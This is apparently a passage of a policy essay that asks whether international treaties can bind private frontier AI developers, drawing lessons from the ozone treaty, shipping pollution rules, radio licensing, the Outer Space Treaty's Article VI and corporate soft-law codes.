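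Suppose that in 1986 a country had two producers. Company A made 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12, and company B made 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 40,000 weighted tonnes. National production was 100,000 weighted tonnes. The country imported 5,000 and exported 15,000, so it consumed 90,000. A 20 percent cut lowers the limits to 80,000 for production and 72,000 for consumption (ignoring a small extra allowance for supplying developing countries). If the government divides the production limit by 1986 shares, A gets 48,000 and B gets 32,000, which lets B make 40,000 actual tonnes of CFC-113. If both use their full quotas and imports stay at 5,000, the country must export at least 13,000 to stay within its consumption limit.

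The United States did much the same. The Environmental Protection Agency gave producers and importers allowances based on how much they had produced or imported in 1986, and let them trade these allowances. Only five American companies made CFCs, so the agency had few accounts to check. Scarcity raised CFC prices, and Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly so that producers would not keep all the gain from higher prices.

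Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties banned CFC imports from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, and later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties could be exempted if they proved that they met the same limits. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to pay their costs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, so a producer can no longer move to a country without obligations. Some producers still break the law, and scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production in 2018.

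### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the market. When two chemists proposed in 1974 that the gases destroyed ozone, DuPont promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then argued for more than ten years that the evidence was insufficient. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit on the growth of production. In March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

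One explanation for DuPont's withdrawal from CFC production is new scientific evidence. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators who had asked the company to stop production, saying that the evidence did not justify it. On 15 March, a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its withdrawal nine days later. Neither the law nor the state of the substitutes had changed much in those three weeks, so the panel's report is the best explanation for the timing.

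Scientific findings explain less of DuPont's change of position in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. By then DuPont had reason to expect new American rules, because environmentalists had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency had agreed to a timetable for deciding on them. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European companies had gone on selling them for that use. If more rules were coming, DuPont was better off if they also bound its foreign competitors.

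European producers suspected a third motive, that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. That seems doubtful, because DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and the British company ICI brought a leading substitute to market at about the same time as DuPont did. But DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, because it could sell substitutes to many of the same customers and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

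DuPont did not support an international limit on CFCs until it expected one in the United States. National regulation may likewise turn some AI developers into supporters of international rules. OpenAI and Anthropic may be harder to persuade, though, because they earn nearly all their money from AI models, while DuPont earned only 2 percent of its money from CFCs.

### Shipowners who choose their regulator

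A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, known as its flag state. The flag state must inspect the ship and enforce the treaties that the state has joined. The owner can be based elsewhere, so a Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia without moving any employees there. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. Critics call such registries flags of convenience. American companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries from offices in Virginia, and shipowners who are unhappy with a registry can switch to another flag.

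This is the regulatory arbitrage that Chesterman fears for AI, but it is easier for shipowners, because an AI developer would at least have to move its legal base or its computers. Governments have limited the damage by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, port authorities must not treat a ship more favourably because its flag state has stayed out of the treaty. An owner therefore gains little by picking a non-party's flag if the ship has to call at a port in a member state, such as Rotterdam.

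European port authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982. They choose ships partly by age, past defects and the flag state's record. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and authorities can ban a ship that they have detained repeatedly. They inspect ships more often if the flag state has a bad record, which delays the ships and costs their owners money. Flag states therefore compete on reputation as well as leniency, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands usually have good records.

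Private bodies called classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, do much of the technical work. They set standards for hulls and machinery and send surveyors to check ships against them. Many flag states also authorise them to issue the certificates that treaties require. Insurers and cargo owners usually insist on a certificate from a reputable society. But the shipowner pays for the survey, which creates a conflict of interest. In 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA, and French courts later convicted RINA for its part in the pollution. Companies paid by AI developers to audit their models would have the same conflict of interest.

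Port inspections also miss ships that avoid strict ports. Many of the tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil despite sanctions use false or obscure flags and sail between countries that do little to check them.

### Mitchell's comparison of two oil rules

After unloading, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the others. The captain then pumped the oily water into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4 percent of the cargo stayed in the tanks after unloading, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker.

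Governments tried two kinds of rule. One limited how much oil captains could discharge. From 1978, a tanker on a ballast voyage could release no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a 100,000-ton cargo. The other, in MARPOL, required owners to install equipment. Depending on the ship's age and size, they had to fit separate tanks for ballast water, or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil so that the residue goes ashore with the cargo.

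*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment rule, and found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. By 1991 more than nine in ten large crude-oil tankers had the equipment that MARPOL required for their age, whereas captains had routinely exceeded the discharge limits. The comparison is stronger evidence than most research on treaties, which often can't tell whether a treaty changed behaviour or governments simply signed up to what they already meant to do. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and companies had strong economic reasons to break both, so differences between countries or decades can't easily explain the result.

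Rules requiring ballast tanks were easier to enforce than limits on discharges, mostly for practical reasons. Catching an illegal discharge meant finding a slick on the open sea, linking it to a ship and persuading the flag state to prosecute. It was easier to check whether a tanker had the required tanks. The owner also had to satisfy a shipbuilder, a classification society and an insurer about them before the tanker sailed, and a port could detain a ship that lacked them. Mitchell (1994) concludes that the successful rules prevented most violations rather than punishing them afterwards.

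One limit of the study is that a ship can have the equipment without using it, particularly for crude-oil washing, which a crew can skip. Washing also recovers oil that the owner can sell, so part of the compliance may reflect the high oil prices of the time. Separate ballast tanks are better evidence because they take up space that could have carried cargo.

For AI, this suggests that governments should be wary of a rule that bans developers from training dangerous models and relies on catching them later. Requiring chips or data centres to record large training runs would be closer to the ballast tank requirement. But engineers had already built tankers with separate ballast tanks when governments made the tanks compulsory, while devices that can reliably report what AI chips are doing are much less mature.

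### The net-zero framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, shows that good design matters little when governments don't want a rule. In April 2025 its members approved a net-zero framework that would make ships use steadily cleaner fuel and charge those that missed their targets. It would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

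When members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) met in October 2025 to adopt its Net-Zero Framework, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The United States and Saudi Arabia had led the opposition, and the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the American government asked the IMO to drop the framework.

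The members met again in London from 30 November 2026 and did not hold the postponed vote. Several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments fall outside the relevant part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The members approved an outline as a basis for further talks, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The outline reopens the emissions targets and would let a company that misses them invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund that would help developing countries. The earliest date for the rules has moved from 2027 to 2029.

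The delay is hard to blame mainly on private ownership. Before the London meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026). They fear a patchwork of national and regional rules. But firms could still disagree about what counts as workable, and some large tanker owners had opposed the 2025 version.

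Shipowners may also have influence through the states where they register their ships. Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026) reports that the Clean Shipping Coalition, a campaign group, named Panama and Liberia among the states pushing against the framework. Under MARPOL, an amendment of this kind fails if parties with half of the world's tonnage object, so registering a ship in Liberia makes Liberia's objection count for more. But both countries are also exposed to American pressure, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether they were responding to shipowners or to the United States.

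### From private telegraphs to licensed radio

An early version of the private-leadership objection arose at the founding of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Twenty states met in Paris in 1865 to agree on rules for international telegrams. The French hosts did not invite Britain, which had one of Europe's largest networks, because private companies ran the British telegraphs, according to *International Telegraph Conference, Paris, 1865*, an article in the ITU's archive. The ITU adds in its own history that national authorities would have to sign the treaty.

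The exclusion lasted only a few years. Britain nationalised its inland telegraphs in 1870 and joined in 1871, but many undersea cables stayed in private hands. According to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*, the members already had a duty to enforce the convention on companies under their control, and they responded by giving private telegraph companies a place in the union's work.

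In the early 1900s the Marconi company dominated radio and generally refused to exchange messages with ships that used its competitors' equipment. A treaty signed in Berlin in 1906 required coastal stations and ships to accept each other's messages whatever equipment they used. Britain, where Marconi was based, had resisted the rule but ratified the treaty, so Marconi lost an important commercial advantage even though the company itself was not a party.

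The ITU's Radio Regulations, which bind its member states, forbid any private person or company to operate a transmitter without a government licence. A satellite network such as Starlink also needs a government to register its frequencies with the ITU. If a station in one country disrupts reception in another, the two governments normally deal with each other. The ITU can help to find the source, but it can't fine anyone. Governments mostly comply because interference also harms their own broadcasters, airlines and phone companies, and because a neighbour can interfere in return. Military radio is largely exempt.

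Some broadcasters tried to escape licensing by going to sea. Radio Caroline began playing pop music to Britain in 1964 from a ship outside territorial waters. The Radio Regulations prohibit such stations, but the British authorities had little power over a foreign ship on the high seas. So in 1967 Parliament made it a crime for British people to work for the pirate stations, supply them or advertise on them. Most closed, though Radio Caroline carried on for years with supplies from abroad. If an AI developer moved to a permissive country, a government could similarly penalise people at home who worked for it, supplied it or bought from it. The developer could still find staff, suppliers and customers elsewhere unless other governments did the same.

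Companies have had a formal place in the modern ITU as Sector Members and Associates since 1992, according to ITU. Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the union had more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations alongside its 194 member states. These organisations pay fees and help to write technical standards, but Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* explains that only governments may vote at the union's conferences. Bremmer and Suleyman want a similar role for AI companies.

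ITU member states also agreed to support international AI standards at the organization's conference in Doha in November 2026, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). The agreement aims to make systems secure and compatible, and does not limit what companies may build.

### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Four conditions helped these treaties to reach private firms, although only the ozone treaty had all of them.

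| Condition | CFCs | Oil tankers | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, five in the United States | Many owners, but fewer shipyards and classification societies | Very many operators |
| Substitutes | New chemicals within a few years | Cleaner ways to handle ballast and wash tanks | Other frequencies |
| Trade leverage | Restrictions on trade with non-parties | Access to ports | Little |
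| Visible equipment | Large chemical plants | Tanks and pipes that inspectors can see | Transmissions that lead back to their source |

Few companies produce frontier AI, and even fewer make the advanced chips it depends on. A government could run a quota system with so few accounts to check. The number of AI producers may not stay small, because the cost of matching last year's best model keeps falling and some developers release their models openly. A treaty would probably work best on the newest models, before other developers can match them.

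Trade restrictions would provide only partial leverage, since a ban on chip sales to non-parties would put little pressure on the United States. Trade in AI products would also be harder to restrict than trade in refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol asked its parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The parties decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers could not identify these goods. Software written with the help of a banned AI model would raise the same problem.

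The largest data centres are easy to see because they need huge buildings, cooling and as much power as a city. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so officials would need access to records or to the machines themselves to tell what a data centre is being used for. Smaller sites that share the work of training would be harder to find.

Of these conditions, frontier AI most clearly lacks substitutes. DuPont's customers wanted cold refrigerators and did not care which gas was inside, but an AI developer's customers pay for capability, which a cap would limit. If a treaty required a safety test instead of a cap, developers would have a substitute to sell only if they knew how to make a model both safe and equally useful. Chemists could measure a new gas's effect on ozone before companies sold it, but researchers have no comparably reliable test for the safety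 of a frontier model.

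## Is a state answerable for its private space companies?

The ozone, shipping and radio treaties oblige governments to regulate companies, but they don't treat a company's conduct as the government's own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closer, because it makes each state party responsible for what its companies do in space. Some writers want a similar rule for AI developers.

### The ordinary rule on private conduct

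A state commits a wrong in international law only if conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its obligations. The rules of attribution set out which conduct counts as the state's own. Lawyers usually take these rules from the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which contains articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

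Ministries, courts and armies always count as the state. A company's conduct counts mainly in these cases:

- The law gives the company governmental authority and it is using that authority, as when a private firm runs a prison (Article 5). The rule would probably have covered the East India Company, to which Chesterman compares today's technology giants, because it ruled territory under a British charter.
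- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

A frontier developer training a model for sale normally fits none of these. Government money makes little difference. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, found that the United States had paid, armed and trained rebels in Nicaragua. It still refused to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that test, a Defense Department contract with OpenAI would not make OpenAI's training runs acts of the United States. But if the department told the company to use a model in a cyberattack, the attack would be an American act.

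A state can also break a duty of its own, the duty of due diligence, by failing to restrain private people. According to the commission's commentary, quoted in a case-law database run by the African human rights institute IHRDA, a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the measures needed to prevent them. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act, but it held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The court treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed it.

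Due diligence requires reasonable effort, not success. A government that supervised a developer properly and was unlucky would not be in breach.

### The smelter at Trail

The best-known case about a private company concerns a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur fumes from the smelter, which the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company owned, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with the rest.

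In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000, of which $16,000 was for timber land and the rest for other land, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). It rejected a claim for local businesses whose customers had become poorer, finding the loss too indirect. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct.

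The decisions changed how the company ran its plant. Under the temporary rules of 1938, if a recorder downstream showed more than one part per million of sulphur dioxide for an hour on a humid day, the smelter had to cut its emissions to no more than 5 tons of sulphur an hour until the reading fell to half that limit. The tribunal found no damage in the United States between October 1937 and October 1940, and then imposed permanent controls.

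But the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Canada had already accepted responsibility in the 1935 convention and promised to carry out the tribunal's decision. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they relied on disputes between US states. They didn't make clear whether Canada was answering for the company's conduct or for its own failure to control the company. Lawyers now mostly cite the case for the duty of due diligence.

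The standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, would be much harder to meet with AI. Recorders could trace the fumes to one smelter, but a government would have to show that a particular model had made a cyberattack possible. Many of the resulting business losses might also be too indirect to count.

### A compromise between Moscow and Washington

The Soviet Union at first wanted to keep companies out of space. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) includes a Soviet draft under which all space activities would be carried out "solely and exclusively by States". This rule would have shut out two American companies. The telephone company AT&T had paid for Telstar, a satellite that relayed television across the Atlantic that summer, and Congress was creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private company.

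The two powers compromised in a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963. The declaration left out the Soviet proposal to reserve space for states (Kolosov 1997, *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*). Companies could operate there, but only with a government's authorisation and continuing supervision, and that government would be responsible for them.

The Soviet Union put almost the same words into its draft treaty in 1966. The American draft had no such clause, but the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet one, according to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* by two NASA lawyers, Dembling and Arons (1967). He asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities". The delegates argued much more about international organisations.

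The United States gave up little by agreeing, because federal agencies already regulated Comsat, the obvious example of a private operator. But Dembling and Arons foresaw that the clause would matter more once private activity in space became common. In their view, it would still prohibit purely private, unregulated activity then, and it required at least some licensing and enforcement.

### Responsibility for conduct and liability for damage

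Article VI, as reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a non-governmental body carries them out. States must also ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and the "appropriate" state party must authorise and continuously supervise private activities. The International Law Commission's articles allow a special rule like this to displace the ordinary rule.

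Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI makes a state responsible for its private space companies. Many think a company's conduct in space counts as the state's own, so the state is in breach as soon as the company does something the treaty forbids. Others think the state is in breach only if it failed to license and supervise the company properly.

In 2019, an Israeli lunar lander that SpaceX had launched from Florida crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of microscopic animals called tardigrades. An American foundation had put them on board, and its founder later said that he had not told the authorities about them. The crash probably didn't cause the harmful contamination that the treaty prohibits. If it had, the stricter interpretation would have made a government answer for something its officials knew nothing about, while under the looser one their ignorance might have been a defence.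 Whether ignorance is a defence would also matter for AI regulators who depend on what developers tell them.

Liability for damage is a separate principle in the summary from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. During the negotiations, India asked whether this meant liability without proof of fault, and the other delegates left the details to a later treaty, which became the Liability Convention of 1972. Under that convention, a launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but for damage to another spacecraft only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault.

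Suppose a private company launches a rocket from Florida, and part of it destroys a $700 million factory in Morocco. Morocco could claim that amount from the United States without proving negligence or first suing the company in an American court. If the same piece had hit a Moroccan satellite, Morocco would have to prove fault.

States have rarely used the convention. The best-known claim came after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, crashed in northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not show how the rules would work for a private company.

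### What an American licence requires

The United States carries out Article VI mainly through licences. SpaceX needs a launch licence from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, before it can launch satellites for Starlink, its internet network. The agency reviews the rocket, the flight path and the payload, and consults other departments about national security, foreign policy and the country's international obligations. The expected number of serious injuries and deaths among the public must not exceed one per 10,000 launches.

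The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellites' radio frequencies and reviews the company's plan for avoiding debris. A satellite in low orbit must generally leave it within five years of finishing its mission. Both agencies can punish a company that breaks its licence.

The launch licence also passes part of the government's liability to the company. The FAA sets how much insurance each launch needs, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. If the FAA had required the maximum in the Moroccan example, the company's insurers would cover the first $500 million, and Congress could provide the other $200 million under a law made for such cases. Congress created a similar arrangement for private nuclear reactors.

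In 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to license them because they might be too small to track reliably. The FCC could not bring the satellites back, but Swarm paid $900,000 in a settlement and accepted five years of closer oversight. The United States could therefore enforce its law against a company that launched from abroad, but in this case it did so only after the launch.

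Supervision is weaker for newer activities, such as repairing satellites or mining the Moon, because no American agency clearly has the power to authorise all of them. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising them. The space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters argues that Article VI is not self-executing, meaning it can't bind American companies until Congress passes a law. Even if that is right, the United States still owes the duty to other states and is answerable for its companies. Like the chemical treaty, though, Article VI depends on national implementation to bind the companies themselves.

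### China's complaint about Starlink

In December 2021 China told the UN Secretary-General that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites (*Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China*, United Nations, 2021). The letter cited Article V of the treaty, under which states report dangers to astronauts. The United Nations record identifies the satellites as Starlink-1095 and Starlink-2305. The South China Morning Post reported that astronauts were on board both times, on 1 July and 21 October (*SpaceX Starlink satellites twice came too close, China tells UN chief*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States, not just SpaceX, of ignoring its treaty obligations (*China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites*, Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

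The American government replied in the *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (United Nations, 2022). According to Breaking Defense (2022), it said it would have warned China directly if there had been a significant probability of collision. It also claimed that China had not tried to contact it about the encounters. SpaceWatch.Global noted that neither government disclosed how close the spacecraft had come, and the UN's space office had no official role in mediating.

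China knew which government to complain to, and that government addressed the complaint instead of disclaiming responsibility for a private company. But there is no sign that the exchange changed what SpaceX did. The company had already said that its satellites avoided collisions automatically.

SpaceX did announce in January 2026 that it would lower about 4,400 satellites during the year to reduce the risk of collisions. A few weeks earlier, it had complained that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed within about 200 metres of one of its own. SpaceX's strong commercial interest in avoiding collisions explains the move better than a diplomatic note from four years before.

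### Coverage in Ukraine

In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that American sanctions barred the company from providing service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers in autumn 2022 to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

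These decisions may have affected the war, but Article VI was of little use to Ukraine. It makes a state responsible for a company's actions only when they breach international law, and the United States had no evident legal duty to provide internet service for a Ukrainian attack.

In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave officials more say over coverage. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. The American government gained influence as a customer and Ukraine by cooperating with the company, and state responsibility seems to have played no part in either case.

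### Unlicensed service in Iran

Iran could rely on a clearer rule, the licensing requirement in the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations. After protests in Iran in 2022, SpaceX began serving smuggled terminals there without an Iranian licence. Iran complained to the union's Radio Regulations Board, which found that the service broke the regulations and asked the United States and Norway to have the terminals disabled. Norway was involved because it had registered some of Starlink's frequencies.

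Starlink continued to operate in Iran. When Iran restricted the internet during its war with Israel in June 2025, Musk announced that Starlink's beams were on. After Iran suppressed protests in January 2026, the American government reportedly smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals into the country.

State responsibility failed here because the responsible government wanted the company to continue. Even someone who thinks Iranians should have uncensored internet access can find this a discouraging precedent for AI. A treaty that made the United States answer for its AI developers would do little if the US government approved of a breach and the other parties could not impose serious consequences for it.

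### Falling debris from Starship

The clearest case of a government changing what SpaceX did concerns Starship, the company's largest rocket. In January 2025 a Starship broke up during a test flight and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. Another failed over the region in March. Britain asked the United States to consider changing the launch site or flight path.

Before the next flight, in May, the FAA expanded the area closed to aircraft from 885 to about 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch when air traffic was lighter. The agency consulted the British, Bahamian, Mexican and Cuban authorities but let the rocket fly over much the same region. It also had its own airline passengers to protect, so Britain's legal position was probably only part of the reason for the new conditions. Still, the FAA could impose them quickly because SpaceX already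 needed its permission to fly.

### The case for an Article VI for AI

Klyman and Piliero recommend that countries take responsibility for their commercial AI developers, as the Outer Space Treaty requires them to do for space companies. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, also draws on the treaty in her book *AI Needs You* (2024), but mainly as an example of rivals cooperating. Chesterman thinks she exaggerates when she compares AI to space as a field where global norms can be written from scratch. Frontier developers already have products, customers and lobbyists, which the space industry of 1967 mostly lacked.

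An AI clause could make each state responsible for any frontier model that a company trains under its jurisdiction, and require the state to authorise and supervise the training. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and a company in Texas exceeded the limit. Without special wording, the American government might reply that the company was not part of the state and that officials had taken reasonable precautions. China would then have to show that those precautions were inadequate, although most of the evidence would be in the United States. Under a strict version of Article VI, China would only have to prove that the training run had taken place.

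The clause would also stop a government from promising restraint and then giving the forbidden work to a contractor. It would apply equally to state laboratories and private companies, so the parties would not need to agree on who should own AI, just as the Soviet Union and the United States did not have to agree on who should own satellites.

### Objections to the clause

Weak enforcement is a serious objection, as the Iranian case shows. Article VI has no court or inspectorate of its own. A similar clause for AI would establish which state was responsible for a breach, but other governments would still need ways to detect the breach and put pressure on that state.

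The ambiguity of "national activities" is easier to fix. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define the phrase or specify which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company. An American developer might train a model in the United Arab Emirates and release it through an Irish subsidiary. The negotiators could make every state involved responsible, just as several launching states can be liable for one rocket. They could also follow Britain's space law, which applies to British companies wherever they operate. This would close the gap that the chemical treaty leaves for companies' conduct abroad.

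States would find liability much harder to accept. A falling rocket does its damage once, and investigators can usually tell whose it was. A developer may have millions of users, and if it releases a model openly, it can't recall the copies. If a criminal in a third country used an American model to attack a German hospital, few American senators would agree that the United States should pay regardless of fault.

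Governments have so far been cautious about much milder duties. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention requires each party to apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other private companies, a party need only address the risks in a way that fits the convention's aims, and may choose its own measures.

However, a state can be responsible for supervising companies without taking on unlimited liability for the damage they cause. The 1967 treaty dealt with liability in a single short article, and governments took another five years to agree on the details. An AI treaty could begin with authorisation and supervision. A later agreement might cover only damage from a developer's own tests, with capped liability and compulsory insurance. Setting the amount of insurance would still require an estimate of the largest probable loss. The FAA can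 estimate this for a rocket because engineers can simulate where the debris might fall, but nobody has a comparable method for a frontier model.

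## Can international norms be addressed to companies directly?

An AI version of the space treaty would take years to negotiate and depend on governments that may not want it, so some people would rather get promises directly from developers. Governments have done this in other industries for decades, almost always through soft law that companies sign or endorse.

States can also deal with companies through a treaty body, such as the International Seabed Authority, which signs contracts with companies to explore the ocean floor for minerals. But each company needs a member state to sponsor it. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had explored under these contracts, instead applied to mine under the law of the United States, which has never joined the treaty.

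The European Union has gone furthest in addressing companies directly. Its regulations, including the AI Act of 2024, bind companies without any national law to implement them, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* But the Union has this power only because its member states transferred it by treaty, so this unusual arrangement still depends on states. The AI recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) are addressed to governments, and they don't legally bind even those.

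### Human rights norms for business

In 2003 a group of UN experts approved draft norms that would have put human rights duties on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the UN's human rights commission declared the following year that the draft had no legal standing. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, then spent six years on a milder text, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, but give companies only a responsibility to respect human rights, based on what society expects of them. Companies should look for the harm their business does, try to prevent it and report on the results. The principles call this company procedure human rights due diligence, which is separate from the state's duty of due diligence.

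No UN body rules on whether a company has complied with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies in industries such as clothing and mining, gave nearly half of them no points for due diligence. Some legislators have made parts of the principles compulsory. France passed a law for its largest companies in 2017, and Germany passed one in 2021. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 but later narrowed it after companies complained about the cost.

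The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976, come with a complaints system. Each of the roughly 50 governments that support the guidelines must run an office, called a national contact point, where a trade union or campaign group can complain about a company. If the office thinks the complaint deserves attention, it offers mediation and later publishes a statement. It can't fine the company or make it take part in mediation.

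Mediation sometimes works. In 2014 the oil company SOCO agreed to stop exploring in Virunga National Park in Congo after the conservation group WWF complained to the British office. But OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 250 complaints in 2015 and found that only about one in seven had led to any remedy. Canada has penalized a company for refusing mediation: in 2015 it withdrew its diplomats' commercial support from China Gold International, which had not taken part in a complaint about a mine in Tibet.

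A union could already complain about a frontier developer under the OECD guidelines, because the 2023 version covers how companies develop, sell and use technology. The OECD has also drawn up guidance on due diligence for AI, but this guidance adds no penalty.

### The security companies' code

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in a Baghdad square. Switzerland then led talks on a code of conduct for private security companies. Companies that sign the code promise to limit their use of force, vet and train their guards, and report incidents. Fifty-eight companies signed in 2010, and more than 700 had signed by 2013. That year, governments, companies and campaign groups set up an association to supervise the code. Members pay fees, need a certificate from an outside auditor and can be expelled. Only about 135 companies joined at the start.

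The security companies that joined had a commercial reason to do so, because large customers wanted the certificate. The US State Department made membership a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats, and the Pentagon requires its security contractors to meet a related standard. Swiss law requires companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to sign the code.

It is harder to tell whether the guards now behave better. Shootings in Iraq became rarer partly because American troops and their contractors left. Companies with other customers could ignore the code, as the Russian group Wagner did when it fought for governments in Africa.

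The American government could make a similar demand of AI developers, but it would have less leverage because it is a minor customer. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models might have more leverage if they all asked for the same certificate.

### What frontier developers have promised

Frontier developers have made several sets of promises since 2023. Only the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a regulator behind it.

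| Text | Main promises | Made to | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect their weights, label AI-made images and sound | US government | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Eleven actions on testing, security and openness | G7 governments | OECD publishes companies' answers without verifying them | Bad publicity |
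| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | British and South Korean governments | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Keep a safety framework, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | EU's AI Office | AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | US government and the public | An auditor that the company hires | No set penalty |

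The Hiroshima code's reporting framework is a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, several of them Japanese firms far from the frontier. Customers and researchers can compare their answers, but a company can describe its best practices and leave out the rest.

These texts also have limited coverage because many states do not belong to the groups that write them. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none.

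### Safety frameworks after Seoul

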